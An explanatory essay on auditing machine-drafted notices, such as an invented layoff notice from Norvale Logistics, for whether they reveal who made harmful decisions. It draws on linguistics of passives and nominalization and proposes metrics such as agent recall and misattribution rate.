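# Testing whether AI-written accounts of harmful decisions still show who was responsible

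## Who did what to whom, and how an account can leave it out

When an organization makes a decision that harms people, somebody usually has to put it in writing, in a document such as an incident report, a layoff notice or a statement explaining a change of policy. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft these texts too. Readers will want to know what happened, and many will also want to know who made the decision, because that is the person or office they would complain or appeal to. A text can describe what happened and omit who decided it without containing a false sentence. Linguists have studied such omissions since at least the 1970s, mostly in text written by people, and several of their methods can also be applied to machine-written text.

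An invented company, Norvale Logistics, supplies the running example. Its source record, meaning the facts that a writer or a model starts from, has four entries:

1. Maria Keller, chief operating officer of Norvale Logistics, ordered the Dunmore depot closed.
2. The board approved the order.
3. The human resources department dismissed 212 workers by email.
4. Keller ended their health cover on 31 May.

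Suppose that the company gives this record to a language model and asks for a notice. The draft that comes back, invented as well, reads:

> Following a strategic review, and with the approval of the board, the difficult decision was made to close the Dunmore depot. As a result, 212 roles were eliminated, and affected colleagues were notified by email. Health coverage ended on 31 May.

The draft mentions a strategic review that isn't in the record, but nothing else in it conflicts with the facts. However, it leaves out the human resources department and Keller, who took two of the four actions. It still mentions the board, so a reader looking for a decision-maker will find the board and may well look no further, even though the board only approved what Keller had ordered.

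### Agents, patients and the forms of a clause

The terms for this come from the study of semantic roles, the parts that participants play in an event. *Semantic Role Labeling* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2023), a chapter of a textbook on language processing, defines the agent as "the volitional causer of an event". It usually calls the participant most directly affected the "theme". "Patient" is a common alternative for someone or something that undergoes a change, and it suits a dismissed worker better. In the third Norvale entry, the human resources department is the agent and the 212 workers are the patient.

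The definition of an agent is looser than it looks. Most agents are living, sentient beings who mean to do what they do, but Jurafsky and Martin concede that any one agent may lack some of these properties, and some schemes therefore treat being an agent as a matter of degree. That is just as well here, since a board is not sentient and nobody stumbles over "the board approved the order". (How precisely an account must identify the party, by name, by office or only by organization, is a harder matter than the grammar.)

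In an active clause with a verb of action, the subject is normally the agent, as in "Keller ended the health cover." In a passive clause, the subject is what would be the object of the active one. The agent either moves into a phrase with "by" ("the health cover was ended by Keller") or drops out ("the health cover was ended"), which makes the clause an agentless passive. In *Fear and loathing of the English passive*, the linguist Pullum (2014) recounts how writing advisers have disapproved of passives in general since the early twentieth century. One detail in his description of the passive matters a good deal for Norvale. An agentless passive such as "212 roles were eliminated" still entails that some person or circumstance was responsible, but leaves open who or what.

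An intransitive verb, one that takes no object, does not imply even that much. "Health coverage ended" would be just as true if the policy had run out. Some verbs can be used with or without an object, as in the textbook pair "John broke the window" and "the window broke". "End" is one of them, so it is very easy to go from "Keller ended the cover" to "the cover ended".

Nominalization turns an action into a noun, such as "the closure", "the decision" or "the approval". The writer can still name the agent. Jurafsky and Martin give "the purchase of the stock by XYZ corporation" as a description of the same event as "XYZ corporation bought the stock". But the grammar does not require an agent, and "the closure" looks complete without one.

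These terms can describe what happened to each entry in the record. The board's approval remains in the draft as a noun with its agent attached. Keller's order became a noun, "the difficult decision", which is the subject of an agentless passive, "was made". The dismissals lost both their agent and their patient, since a department dismisses workers in the record but roles undergo elimination in the draft. The workers appear in the next clause as "affected colleagues", but the action there is notification, which is much milder than dismissal. In that clause, "by email" gives the means and not an agent, so a crude search for "by" after a passive verb would wrongly credit the draft with naming someone. The last sentence, on the health cover, is grammatically active.

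### An ordering of causal clarity

*Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) ranks such forms on a scale from the clearest about causation to the most obscure. It studies human-written American television news about killings by police. Its baseline is the plain active sentence "a police officer killed a man", and the scale ranks four departures from it, taken from Michael Toolan's linguistics textbook on narrative. The fourth Norvale entry fits the scale as follows.

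| Form | Norvale example | What remains of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Keller ended the workers' health cover. | Named, as the subject |
| Passive | The workers' health cover was ended by Keller. | Named, after "by" |
| Nominalization | The workers lost their health cover in a management-led restructuring. | A hint of who took part |
| No agent | The workers' health cover was ended. | An implication that someone or something ended it |
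| Intransitive | The workers' health cover ended. | Nothing |

"Management-led restructuring" is modeled on "officer-involved shooting", the phrase that gives the study its title. That phrase mentions the officer but does not specify whether the officer fired or whether anybody died.

The scale is useful, though it has less support than its neatness suggests. The four forms are Toolan's, but the ranking is the researchers' own, defined by the order in which they introduce the forms. Their experiment on readers used the passive, the agentless passive and the intransitive, but not nominalization, so its middle place is supported only by argument and is the least secure of the five. A nominalization can name the person responsible as fully as a passive does, as in "the termination of health cover by Keller", or omit her as an agentless passive does, as in "the termination of health cover". The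 researchers also point out that the forms overlap. Both "a person was killed in an officer-involved shooting" and "the difficult decision was made" contain an agentless passive and a nominalization.

Moreno-Medina and colleagues use two summary labels. A sentence has "any obfuscation" if it uses any of the four forms, so the label covers "a man was killed by a police officer", even though that sentence mentions the officer. A sentence has "no explicit agent" only if it is of the agentless or intransitive type. The narrower label is the better guide for an audit of whether readers can find out who acted, although it would miss a nominalization inside an active sentence.

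Sources also disagree about the long passive, which keeps its "by" phrase. Moreno-Medina and colleagues regard an officer mentioned at the end of the sentence as less salient. Language Log's *The passive in English*, an explainer on a blog by linguists, argues instead that the end of the verb phrase is an ideal place for whatever the writer wants to stress, so a passive can emphasize the culprit. Both may be right about different sentences. Neither disputes that the agent is still in the text, but only experiments with readers can settle how the agent's position affects blame.

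### Why counting passives is not an audit

Counting the passive sentences in a draft does not measure how much responsibility the draft conceals, because a passive sentence can still name who acted. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) scores what people say on calls between companies and investors by the share of sentences that are passive, using a rule-based parser to classify each sentence as passive or not. Its examples include "the forecast was revised by the analysts" and "the forecast was revised". Both raise the score equally, but only the second omits who revised the forecast.

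By that formula the Norvale draft scores two out of three. Its one active sentence, which keeps the score down, is the one about the health cover, the most obscure of all on the scale above. Two rewrites (invented again) push the problem to its limit. Here every sentence is passive:

> Maria Keller, the chief operating officer, ordered the closure of the Dunmore depot, and the board approved it. The human resources department dismissed 212 workers by email. Keller ended their health cover on 31 May.

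It is clumsy, it gets the worst possible score, and it names the agent of all four actions. The next version has no passive clause anywhere and scores zero:

> A strategic review led to the closure of the Dunmore depot. As a result, 212 roles disappeared, and an email informed colleagues. Health coverage ended on 31 May.

This one names nobody and no longer even mentions the board. If a company told its model to avoid the passive, as many style guides advise, the model could write something like this.

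A sentence can leave out the person responsible by making a thing its subject, as in "a strategic review led to the closure". Jurafsky and Martin give a physical example, "the rock broke the window", where the subject is an instrument and whoever threw the rock is missing. Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, gives an institutional example, "policy requires disclosure", where an abstract noun stands in for the administrators who wrote the policy and the procedures that approved it. A sentence with an active verb and a review, a policy or an email as its subject reads easily, and an inattentive reader may not notice that it doesn't mention who acted.

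Making a sentence passive and deleting its agent are separate operations in machine rewriting too. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) contains a prompt that directs a model to convert statements between active and passive and to keep any agent in a "by" phrase. The prompt is evidence of how researchers specify the task, not of how reliably models perform it.

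People who look for passives by eye do not do much better than the formula. Pullum collected published complaints about the passive and found that many of the sentences criticized were active. "Mistakes happened", "a struggle ensued" and "bombs land" are all active clauses. So is "five girls have died", which a BBC journalist offered as an example of the passive constructions that the broadcaster uses to soften upsetting news. In these cases the critics had correctly noticed that the agent was missing, but they were wrong to call the sentences passive. Pullum rejects redefining "passive" as "vague about who did it", which is what it seems to mean in ordinary speech, because other complaints on his list concern sentences whose agent is clear, such as a newspaper's admission that its columnist "failed to attribute a paragraph". An audit should therefore ask annotators who did it, and should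 never ask them to mark the passives.

Poudyal counted passives and nominalizations in 366 published titles and abstracts about generative AI in higher education, which are academic prose and not accounts drafted by a model. Simple pattern rules found 800 passives, 780 of them without an agent, and 1,152 nominalizations related to responsibility, such as "governance" and "verification". A passive is evidently a fair warning sign in that genre, but a tool that checked only for passives would have missed the nominalizations, which were more common. The comparison is rough, because Poudyal calls the counts diagnostic indicators and not exact annotations, and because the literature search used terms like "accountability" and "governance", which was bound to bring in papers full of those nouns.

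### Three ways to test a draft

A better audit uses the source record to identify the responsible party, meaning the person, office or organization that took or authorized the harmful action, and then checks whether someone who has only the draft can work out who that was. In a parser test, auditors use software to label the agent and patient of each action in the draft (semantic role labeling) and group the expressions that refer to the same person (coreference resolution), then compare the result with the record. In an annotator test, a person or a language model reads the draft and names whoever took each action. In a reader test, different people read different accounts of the same events, and auditors compare how much blame they assign and to whom.

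The three can disagree about a single clause, such as "the difficult decision was made". A parser will find no agent for "made". It may find none for "decision" either, because some collections of labelled sentences used to train parsers cover only verbs. Jurafsky and Martin describe a separate project, NomBank, that adds nouns. An annotator may assume that senior management decides on depot closures and answer "the company's leadership", or may notice the board mentioned two phrases earlier and answer "the board". Members of the public may blame Norvale as a whole without asking who made the decision.

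Critical linguists, who study how language serves power, have long argued that agentless passives and nominalizations mystify readers by obscuring who did what. Lingle (2018), in *Nominalizations, agentless passives and social actor mystification*, a thesis on newspaper editorials about the Greek financial crisis, counters that readers can automatically infer missing information from cues in the text and from what they already know. If readers do fill such gaps, a parser will report losses that don't affect what readers understand. This objection is stronger for a famous event with well-known participants than for a depot closure that most readers will first learn about from the notice itself. In the Norvale draft, the cues point to the board, which did not give the order.

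All three tests need the source record, because an account can have an honest reason for not naming the agent. Pullum notes that an agentless passive is not evasive when the agent is unknown or irrelevant. When Moreno-Medina and colleagues compared coverage of police killings with coverage of other homicides, they included only those other homicides in which the suspect's name was known, because a reporter cannot name a killer whom nobody has identified. "212 roles were eliminated" is an omission because Norvale knew that its human resources department had dismissed 212 people and had put that in the record it gave to the model.

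## What it takes for a responsible party to be identifiable

A reader cannot identify Maria Keller from the Norvale draft, because it mentions neither her name nor her office. The clause about eliminated roles also omits the 212 workers, but a reader can easily recognize them as the "affected colleagues" in the next clause. An audit should therefore treat the two omissions differently.

### Suppressed and backgrounded actors

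Van Leeuwen's *The representation of social actors* (1996) has terms for this difference. His main example is a human-written feature on immigration that the *Sydney Morning Herald* ran in May 1990. In his terms, a writer suppresses an actor by mentioning the action but not mentioning the actor anywhere in the text. A writer backgrounds an actor by leaving them out of the clause about the action but mentioning them elsewhere, so that readers can infer who acted "with reasonable (though never total) certainty". The Norvale draft suppresses Keller and backgrounds the workers.

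A text can also leave out the action along with the actor, which van Leeuwen calls radical exclusion. This leaves no trace in the text, so it can be detected only by comparing different accounts of the same thing. Van Leeuwen found that fathers were missing from texts about schooling written for teachers but appeared in many children's stories. For a machine-written draft, the source record serves as the other account. If the Norvale notice lost its last sentence, readers could not learn from it that the health cover had ended, so they would not know to ask who ended it. An auditor who compared the notice with the record would see the omission.

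Suppression at least leaves the reader asking who acted. The *Herald* article refers to surveys of public opinion on immigration but never mentions who conducted them, which, as van Leeuwen points out, removes one way of contesting the results. A dismissed worker who wants to appeal has much the same problem when the account omits who made the decision.

He finds suppression in places where a search for passives and action nouns would miss it. In the phrase "legitimate fears", the adjective hides who judged the fears to be legitimate. "To maintain this policy is hard" leaves out who maintains it. In a children's story, "the door of the playhouse opened and the teacher looked in". Readers will assume the teacher opened the door, although it might have been the wind.

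Writers can also identify an actor in places a grammatical search would miss. In one sentence of the *Herald* article, people of Asian descent receive "a sudden cold-shoulder from neighbours and co-workers". The people shunned are the subject of the verb, but the sentence still identifies who shunned them. A Norvale notice could similarly read "212 workers received notice of dismissal from the human resources department", which makes the victims the subject and still identifies the department. Van Leeuwen therefore starts with who did what and then asks how the language expresses it. An audit should likewise start with each action in the record and accept any wording in the draft that lets a reader identify the responsible party.

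Backgrounding is usually a milder fault than suppression, but readers have to infer who acted, and they can get it wrong when a text mentions one participant and suppresses another. A reader who attributes Keller's decision to the board has used the same method that would correctly identify a backgrounded actor, and the draft contains no sign that the method fails here. Van Leeuwen concedes that it is often hard to tell whether a suppressed actor is meant to be retrievable by the reader, or even by the writer. From the draft alone, it is also hard to tell whether a decision-maker has been backgrounded, or suppressed while someone else is mentioned.

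### Knowing that someone acted

There is good experimental evidence that people who read a passive sentence understand that somebody performed the action. That evidence comes from sentences researchers wrote for the experiments, and it is too narrow to support a defence of the Norvale notice on the grounds that everybody understands somebody made the decision.

*Implicit Argument Inferences in On-Line Comprehension* (Mauner, Tanenhaus and Carlson, 1992) used purpose clauses to test whether readers mentally supply an agent when a passive sentence doesn't name one. "The ship was sunk to collect a settlement from the insurance company" makes sense because whoever sank the ship could have wanted the money. "The ship sank to collect a settlement from the insurance company" is odd because the sentence doesn't imply anyone who could have wanted it. If readers do supply an agent for the passive,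 they should understand the purpose clause easily there but have trouble with it after an intransitive verb such as "sank".

In the first experiment, 26 students at the University of Rochester read such sentences one word at a time, pressing one button as long as the sentence made sense and another as soon as it stopped making sense. Each student saw ten agentless passives and ten intransitives, mixed with 36 unrelated sentences. Students rejected significantly more of the intransitive sentences at the verb of the purpose clause ("collect" in the example), the earliest point at which a difference could appear.

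That left open whether readers already had an agent in mind or quickly worked one out when they reached "collect". In a second experiment, 40 students also read versions that named the agent, such as "the ship was sunk by one of its owners". If working out an agent took effort, the students should have slowed down at the start of the purpose clause after an agentless passive. They did not, and they found the agentless passives just as acceptable as the versions with a named agent. They again had trouble with the intransitives.

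Mauner, Tanenhaus and Carlson (1995), in *Implicit Arguments in Sentence Processing*, extended this to four experiments and concluded that readers routinely encode the unnamed agent. One experiment showed that the button task could detect small differences between simple inferences, which makes it less likely that agentless passives were no slower only because the task was insensitive. Another found that an intransitive caused difficulty only if its subject, such as a ship, was unlikely to have the stated purpose. A company is a likelier candidate, so by that logic "Norvale shrank to protect its margins" should read smoothly, although it names nobody who made the decision.

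*Lexical encoding of event participant information* (1999) later used reading times and eye movements to trace readers' awareness of an unnamed agent to the verb's meaning, which they access as soon as they recognize the word, rather than to general reasoning about events. *Linguistic vs. Conceptual Sources of Implicit Agents in Sentence Comprehension* notes that the 1995 results alone could not settle this. It also compares passive and intransitive uses of verbs such as "sell", where even the intransitive logically requires an agent. People were equally accurate at spotting contradictions after both. So some intransitives, unlike "health coverage ended", still imply an agent, and readers of "the Dunmore site sold in June" can tell that there was a seller.

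However, readers encode very little about the unnamed agent. Mauner and colleagues give the example "The United Fund asked John for a contribution. John donated five dollars," where readers fill in the unnamed recipient from the first sentence. They argue that the unnamed agent of "the ship was sunk" does not refer back to anyone in this way. They use this difference to explain why a 1989 study by MacDonald found no reliable sign that such passives bring a previously mentioned candidate to mind. If they are right, readers of "212 roles were eliminated" understand that there was an agent, but nothing in the sentence indicates who it was. Linking the agent to the board or to human resources takes a separate inference from context. The experiments used isolated sentences, so they don't show how often readers of a whole notice make that inference or how often they get it right.

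A writer can also mention an agent without saying who it is. Van Leeuwen cites a sentence from a children's book, "Someone had put flowers on the teacher's desk", and comments that the writer treats the person's identity as irrelevant to the reader. "Someone ended the workers' health cover" would at least show that someone acted, which "health coverage ended" does not, but a worker still could not tell from it where to send a complaint. For a responsible party to be identifiable, readers must be able to work out which particular person, office or organization it is.

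### The argument over nominalization

Critical linguists are more suspicious of action nouns than of passives, which at least imply an agent. Roger Fowler and his colleagues, often called the East Anglian group, argued in 1979 that action nouns let writers of official and journalistic prose leave out who did what. The headline "Attack on Protestors" omits the attackers, whereas using "attack" as an active verb requires a subject, as in "Police Attack Protestors". The linguist Ronald Langacker later observed that the change is easy in only one direction. Anyone who knows English can turn "police attack protestors" into "an attack on protestors occurred", but they can't recover the first sentence from the second because it doesn't mention the police.

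Billig (2008), in *The Language of Critical Discourse Analysis*, accepted the point about lost information but criticized the analysts' own prose. In his view, they warned against passives and action nouns while using many of both. Norman Fairclough, for instance, had written that nominalization "can obfuscate agency, and therefore responsibility". Billig objected that only people can obfuscate, and that they use nouns to do it. He compared such sentences to economists' talk of "market forces" that dictate or forbid, where a noun for what many people do becomes the subject of the verb and the sentence no longer mentions those people.

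Van Dijk, Fairclough and Martin replied in the same journal. According to Billig's (2008) rejoinder, Van Dijk thought the problem was particular cases of abuse, while Billig thought it was broader. Fairclough (2008), in *The language of critical discourse analysis*, thanked Billig for putting the cat among the pigeons, then asked whether he should be using such metaphors, since people often use them when trying to manipulate others. The joke can be read as an objection that if we gave up every form of language somebody has used to mislead, we would have little left to write with.

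Billig and van Dijk therefore disagree less than they first seem to. Billig blamed habits of writing and van Dijk blamed particular abuses, but on both views a noun by itself conceals nothing. The most useful part of Billig's article for an audit is its list of five things analysts mean by "nominalization", two of which matter here. In the first, a writer describes an action in a full clause and later refers to it with a noun, as in "Keller ordered the Dunmore depot closed. The closure took effect in May." This is harmless because the reader already knows who ordered the closure. In the second, one text has the full clause and another repeats its content using only the noun, as happened to Keller's order between the record and the draft. Comparing the draft with the record distinguishes these two cases, whereas counting action nouns does not.

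Comparing the texts also avoids a problem Billig raised with the East Anglian group's work. The group described nominalization as a transformation of verbs into nouns, but denied that the writers they studied had necessarily thought of the active sentence first. This left it unclear who had transformed what. The question would be harder still with a language model, but an auditor does not need to answer it, because the change can be seen by comparing "Keller ordered" in the record with "the difficult decision was made" in the draft.

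Billig remarks that writers who turn passives into actives have to supply extra information. This is a good argument for the active voice so long as the writer has that information. If the record doesn't show who acted, a model can write actively only by inventing someone or by using a subject such as "a strategic review".

### A definition of erasure, and what a draft can be faulted for

*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, June 2026) gives a general definition of what it means for a language system to erase someone or something. The paper is conceptual and does not measure any system. The researchers based the definition on earlier scholarship and discussions of sample outputs. An auditor must specify all six of its components before claiming that erasure has occurred.

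Erasure is the *de-emphasis* of a *target* relative to a better *alternative* text. The target is whoever or whatever the text is supposed to have erased, and the *object of analysis* is the text or behaviour being examined. *Base knowledge* is the information the text ought to reflect. *Background conditions* are existing social or historical patterns, or past behaviour of AI systems, that it would be wrong to reproduce. The alternative reflects the same base knowledge but contributes less to those patterns. De-emphasis is the difference between the two texts that makes the target less prominent in the actual one.

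Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose summary of a news article about a police shooting ends "He then died in an officer-involved shooting." They adapted the example from criticism of human journalism, including the American study of police killings by Moreno-Medina and colleagues, and they leave open whether summarization systems reproduce the pattern. The same six components fit the Norvale notice.

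| Component | Police-shooting summary | Norvale notice |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The officers' role in the killing | The roles of Keller and the human resources department |
| Object of analysis | The machine-written summary | The machine-written notice |
| Base knowledge | The news article | The source record |
| Background conditions | News media that play down deadly force by police | Institutions that announce harmful decisions without naming who made them |
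| Alternative | "police officers shot and killed him" | "Keller ended the workers' health cover" |
| De-emphasis | Wording that leaves the shooter unclear | Wording that removes the agent |

The word "erasure" usually suggests harm to whoever is left out, and the framework covers such cases, including a meeting summary that omits an employee whose contributions colleagues have routinely overlooked. Those left out of the police summary and the Norvale notice may be glad of it. Liu and colleagues' framework covers these cases too, because the people harmed need not be the ones left out. They cite the argument that accounts of endangered languages that omit the colonial states harm Indigenous communities, not the states. By the same reasoning, leaving Keller out harms the workers.

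An audit of a single notice cannot establish the background conditions. To call the Norvale draft erasure, an auditor would need to show that institutions habitually obscure who made such decisions. There is some evidence of this habit in human writing. Van Leeuwen cites a study by Tony Trew of how *The Times* and the *Rhodesian Herald* reported "riots" in 1975 at which police had opened fire and killed demonstrators. Both papers left the police out of their accounts of the killing. But evidence about newspapers in 1975 does not settle whether layoff notices do the same now. It seems more sensible to measure the omission first and argue afterwards about whether to call it erasure. Liu and colleagues explicitly allow practitioners to specify the components in any order.

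The base knowledge component protects a draft from unfair criticism. Liu and colleagues observe that people generally expect a summary to contain only what is in the original. If a source never mentioned anyone's nationality, it would be unfair to fault the summary for leaving nationalities out. It is easier to overlook that the alternative wording must also contain only what is in the source. If the article about the shooting reported that officers fired the fatal shots, then "Police officers shot and killed him" is a fair correction, and the summary is at fault. But if the article said only "officer-involved shooting" and gave no indication of who fired, the same correction would add a claim that the source doesn't support. The claim might be true, but a system that fills gaps with likely culprits will sooner or later accuse the wrong person.

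How far base knowledge extends depends on the task. Liu and colleagues point out that people may expect a general question-answering system to draw on knowledge well beyond what it learned in training, and that expectations vary between users. The limit is clearer for a notice based on a fixed record, provided the auditor sets it before reading the draft. Otherwise the auditor may fault the model for not knowing something that came out later.

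This leaves a loophole, because a company that doesn't want Keller's name in the notice can keep it out of the record by writing "closure ordered." The model's draft would then rightly pass, since the record contained no name for it to omit. The remedy is to audit the record as well, comparing it with the emails, minutes and authorizations used to compile it. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the record becomes the object of analysis and those documents become the base knowledge.

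### Four levels of identification

Once it is clear from the record who was responsible, an auditor has to decide how precisely the draft must identify them. Four levels of precision are enough for most documents. They are shown here for the health cover.

| Identification level | What the draft might contain |
|---|---|
| Named person | Maria Keller ended the workers' health cover. |
| Office or body | The chief operating officer ended the workers' health cover. |
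| Organization only | Norvale ended the workers' health cover. |
| Not at all | The workers' health cover ended. |

The boundary between the top two levels is less firm than it looks in the table. Van Leeuwen distinguishes nominating people (giving their unique identity, usually by name) from categorizing them by what they do or are. He adds that a title can work like a name when only one person in the context holds the position. Norvale has one chief operating officer, so anyone who can look up that title can identify Keller, which they could not do from "a manager". "Management" and "senior leadership" should count as organization only unless the record defines them as specific bodies, because otherwise they tell the reader little more than the company's name.

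The levels rank descriptions by precision, and a more precise description is not always more useful. A warehouse worker who has never heard of Maria Keller may learn more from "the chief operating officer", which indicates her position in the company and whom she answers to. A good notice therefore gives both her name and her title.

Readers can easily identify the organization in a document like this because Norvale's name will be at the top of the page. They can attribute almost any passive sentence in the notice to Norvale, even when the sentence doesn't name it. If auditors count the letterhead, most official notices will score well on organization-only identification, however little they disclose. Auditors should decide beforehand whether to count it and report the finer levels separately.

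### Agent recall and misattribution rate

Two measures follow from this. Let *N* be the number of harmful actions in the record for which it identifies a responsible party. For each of them, somebody or something (an annotator, say, or a parser) tries to recover the party from the draft alone. Let *C* be the number of correct answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *U* the number of actions for which the draft yields no answer, so that *C* + *W* + *U* = *N*. Then:

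> Agent recall = *C* / *N*
>
> Misattribution rate = *W* / *N*

Suppose a record contains ten harmful actions with known responsible parties. An annotator who reads the draft identifies six correctly, attributes to the board two that an executive took, and can't answer for the other two. Agent recall is 60% and the misattribution rate is 20%. With another draft, the annotator might also get six right but leave the other four blank, for a misattribution rate of zero. Both drafts fail to show who was responsible for four actions, but the first also leads people to complain to the wrong office, so the two rates should be reported together.

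*N* includes actions for which the draft gives no answer, so a very vague draft can have a low misattribution rate and still mislead most people who think they have found an answer. For example, with one right answer, one wrong answer and eight blanks, the rate is 10%, but half the answers are wrong. Where blanks are common, auditors should also report *W* / (*C* + *W*), the share of answers that are wrong.

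In these formulas, "correct" means correct at any level down to the organization. To find recall at a stricter level, an auditor counts only the correct answers that are at least that specific, and divides by the number of actions for which the record is at least that specific. The record attributes the dismissal of the 212 workers to the human resources department and names no individual, so it would be unreasonable to mark the draft down for not naming one.

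A true but imprecise answer is not a misattribution. If Keller ended the health cover and the reader answers "Norvale", the answer is right at the organization level but not specific enough at the others. If the reader answers "the board", the answer is wrong. The auditor should not accept it just because the board is part of Norvale, since the same reasoning would make any employee an acceptable answer.

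Actions that the draft omits entirely count toward both *N* and *U*, but they also need a separate tally, because adding a missing action is a different repair from naming the agent of a reported one.

### Cases that strain the standard

Some records do not identify a responsible party because nobody knows who it was. For example, a warehouse finds that someone disabled a smoke alarm, but an investigation fails to discover who. That action is excluded from *N*, so using a passive does not lower the draft's score. A sentence such as "the investigation could not establish who disabled the alarm" would still be better, because a passive alone doesn't show readers whether the person is unknown or the draft has left them out. The exclusion also means that neither formula will detect the problem if the model confidently blames the night supervisor. Auditors therefore need a separate tally of unsupported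 attributions, meaning cases where the draft names someone for an action but the record does not establish who did it.

Joint decisions are easiest to handle by splitting them into separate actions. The Norvale record already separates Keller's closure order from the board's approval of it, so a draft can get one right and the other wrong. When two executives sign the same order, the action can't be split, and the fairest method is to count each pairing of an action with a party. A draft that names only one of the two signatories then scores one out of two. It has omitted a responsible party but hasn't named a wrong one.

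A board vote is different because the board acts as a body, so "the board" is a complete answer unless the record lists how members voted. The phrase can still suggest that members agreed when they didn't. Van Leeuwen notes that the *Herald* article refers to experts collectively, for example as "the committee", and that this helps to signal agreement. Similarly, "the board approved the order" could describe a unanimous vote or a five-to-four one. If the record includes the split and it matters to readers, it should be treated as a separate fact.

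Orders carried out by subordinates cause the most trouble in practice, because both the person who gave the order and the person who carried it out are correct answers to "who did it?" Suppose that a regional director orders a site manager to lock out the night shift, and the manager does so. A draft that reads "the site manager locked out the night shift" is accurate, uses the active voice and names a real agent, but it omits the director. An account can also omit the people who carry out an order. In the *Herald* article the government is prominent, while those who would have to do what van Leeuwen calls the "dirty work" of actually stopping immigrants never appear. The record should therefore list the order and its execution as separate actions, and annotators should answer separately who gave the order and who carried it out.

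An auditor must not add orders that the record doesn't contain. Keller ordered the depot closed, and human resources dismissed the workers. The record has no entry showing that she ordered the dismissals too, though she may well have. Attributing them to her in a draft would be misattribution, however plausible it sounded.

Software can be the grammatical agent of a sentence, but a worker cannot appeal to it. "The scheduling system cancelled 30 shifts" may be literally true, but a responsible party has to be a person, an office or an organization. The system is better treated as an instrument, like the rock that breaks a window in Jurafsky and Martin's example. The record should show who deployed the system with the power to cancel shifts, who set the rule it applied and whether anyone reviewed the cancellations. If the record shows that the operations department set the rule, then "the scheduling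 system cancelled 30 shifts under a rule set by the operations department" meets the standard, even though no person chose those 30 shifts. If the record names only the system, the draft cannot identify a responsible party, and the fault lies with whoever kept the record. "The algorithm decided" deserves the same suspicion as "market forces dictate", for the reason Billig gave.

A writer may also have good reason to withhold a name. The person may be a junior employee, a child or someone facing threats, or the law may forbid publication. Van Leeuwen describes a compromise called name obscuration, in which a letter or number replaces the name, as in "Mr X". Readers can then follow a particular individual through the text without learning who it is. They can see, for example, that the person who reported a fault had also caused it. Naming a role often achieves the same thing and reads more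 naturally. In a small workplace, though, "the night-shift pharmacist" may identify the person as clearly as a name would, and the writer may have to say "the pharmacy" instead.

When a draft isn't allowed to identify the responsible party as specifically as the test requires, the auditor should lower the required level and score the draft against that. For example, if a draft may identify only the pharmacy and does so, it gets full marks. The exemption and the reason for it must be written down before the draft is produced. Otherwise, a company could protect its executives by deciding afterwards that their names were too sensitive to print.

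### Blameless reviews

Some institutions leave names out on principle. After an outage, many software teams hold a "blameless review", in which they work out what happened and what to change, on the understanding that nobody will be punished for an honest mistake. Hospitals have similar practices for reviewing treatment errors.

The case for keeping blame out of reports is strong. People who expect punishment have a reason to hide their mistakes, and an organization cannot fix problems it doesn't know about. Blame also tends to end an investigation too early. If a nurse gives the wrong drug, an investigator may write "nurse error" and stop, even though the two drugs came in nearly identical packaging and the ward was short of staff. A replacement nurse would still have to tell the same two packages apart. On this view, a test that rewards drafts for identifying whoever did the harm would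 push a model towards the wrong kind of report.

A report can identify a role without blaming the person who filled it, and agent recall measures only the identification. Compare "the wrong server was restarted" with "the on-call engineer restarted the wrong server, because the labels on the two differed by one character". The second version names nobody and is no more accusing. It is also much more useful, because it shows where in the work the mistake arose and what made it easy to make. A review that leaves out roles as well as names omits information needed for its purpose.

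Using roles does not fully remove the difficulty. Colleagues usually know who was on call that night, so the protection depends on who will read the report and whether managers keep their promise. A report can also be unfair if it identifies only the role closest to the harm. "The nurse gave the wrong drug" identifies the nurse but omits the manager who cut the shift and the committee that bought the similar packaging. The record should also include their decisions and the party responsible for each, so that the draft can be checked for them as for any other decision.

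Blamelessness is meant to protect people who made mistakes while trying to do their jobs, so that they will speak freely about them. Keller's closure of the depot was a deliberate decision within her authority, not a mistake, and no inquiry depends on her feeling safe enough to admit it. An auditor could reasonably require an outage report to give only a role, but a layoff notice to give the name or office of whoever made the decision.

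## Tests with parsers

An auditor can score a single layoff notice by reading it next to the source record, but scoring ten thousand calls for a parser test, in which software does most of the reading. The software treats every draft the same way. A human reader might assume that a chief operating officer is the person most likely to have closed a depot, but a conventional parser doesn't use such assumptions. However, it can recover only information that is in the wording, and it sometimes misses some of that.

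### From a sentence to a responsible party

The software first has to find the passages that report the harm. A notice may report dismissals with phrases such as "let go", "released", "impacted" or, as in the Norvale draft, "212 roles were eliminated". An auditor who searches only for "dismiss" will conclude that the draft omits the dismissals, when it reports them but omits who carried them out.

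The next step is coreference resolution. Suppose a fuller notice reads "Maria Keller joined Norvale in 2021. She ordered the closure in March." If the software doesn't link "she" to "Maria Keller", the agent of "ordered" is a pronoun that matches nobody in the record.

Semantic role labeling then marks the participants of each verb. Many systems use the labels of PropBank, a collection of sentences in which annotators marked these roles by hand. In Moreno-Medina and colleagues' summary, ARG0 is usually the agent and ARG1 is usually the patient, while higher numbers cover roles such as instruments and end points. But in "a strategic review led to the closure", a labeler may well mark the review as ARG0, even though the sentence names no person or body that anyone could appeal to.

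The auditor therefore has to match each extracted agent to a party in the record. "Ms Keller" and "the chief operating officer" both match Maria Keller, "management" matches only the organization, and "a strategic review" matches nobody. The auditor then classifies each action as correct, wrong or unanswered, and notes how precisely each correct answer identifies the party.

For the Norvale draft, a verb-only parser that made no mistakes would return this:

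| Action in the record | Wording in the draft | Agent returned | Party in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to close the depot | "the difficult decision was made to close the Dunmore depot" | None | Maria Keller |
| Approval of the order | "with the approval of the board" | None (no verb) | The board |
| Dismissals | "212 roles were eliminated" | None | Human resources department |
| End of health cover | "Health coverage ended" | None | Maria Keller |

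Agent recall is zero out of four. The misattribution rate is zero too, because the parser gives no wrong answers.

### Action nouns

The draft mentions the board as the agent of a noun, "approval", which a verb-only parser ignores. NomBank, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, applies PropBank's labeling scheme to nouns. A labeler trained on NomBank can mark the board as the ARG0 of "approval", which raises agent recall for the Norvale draft to 25%.

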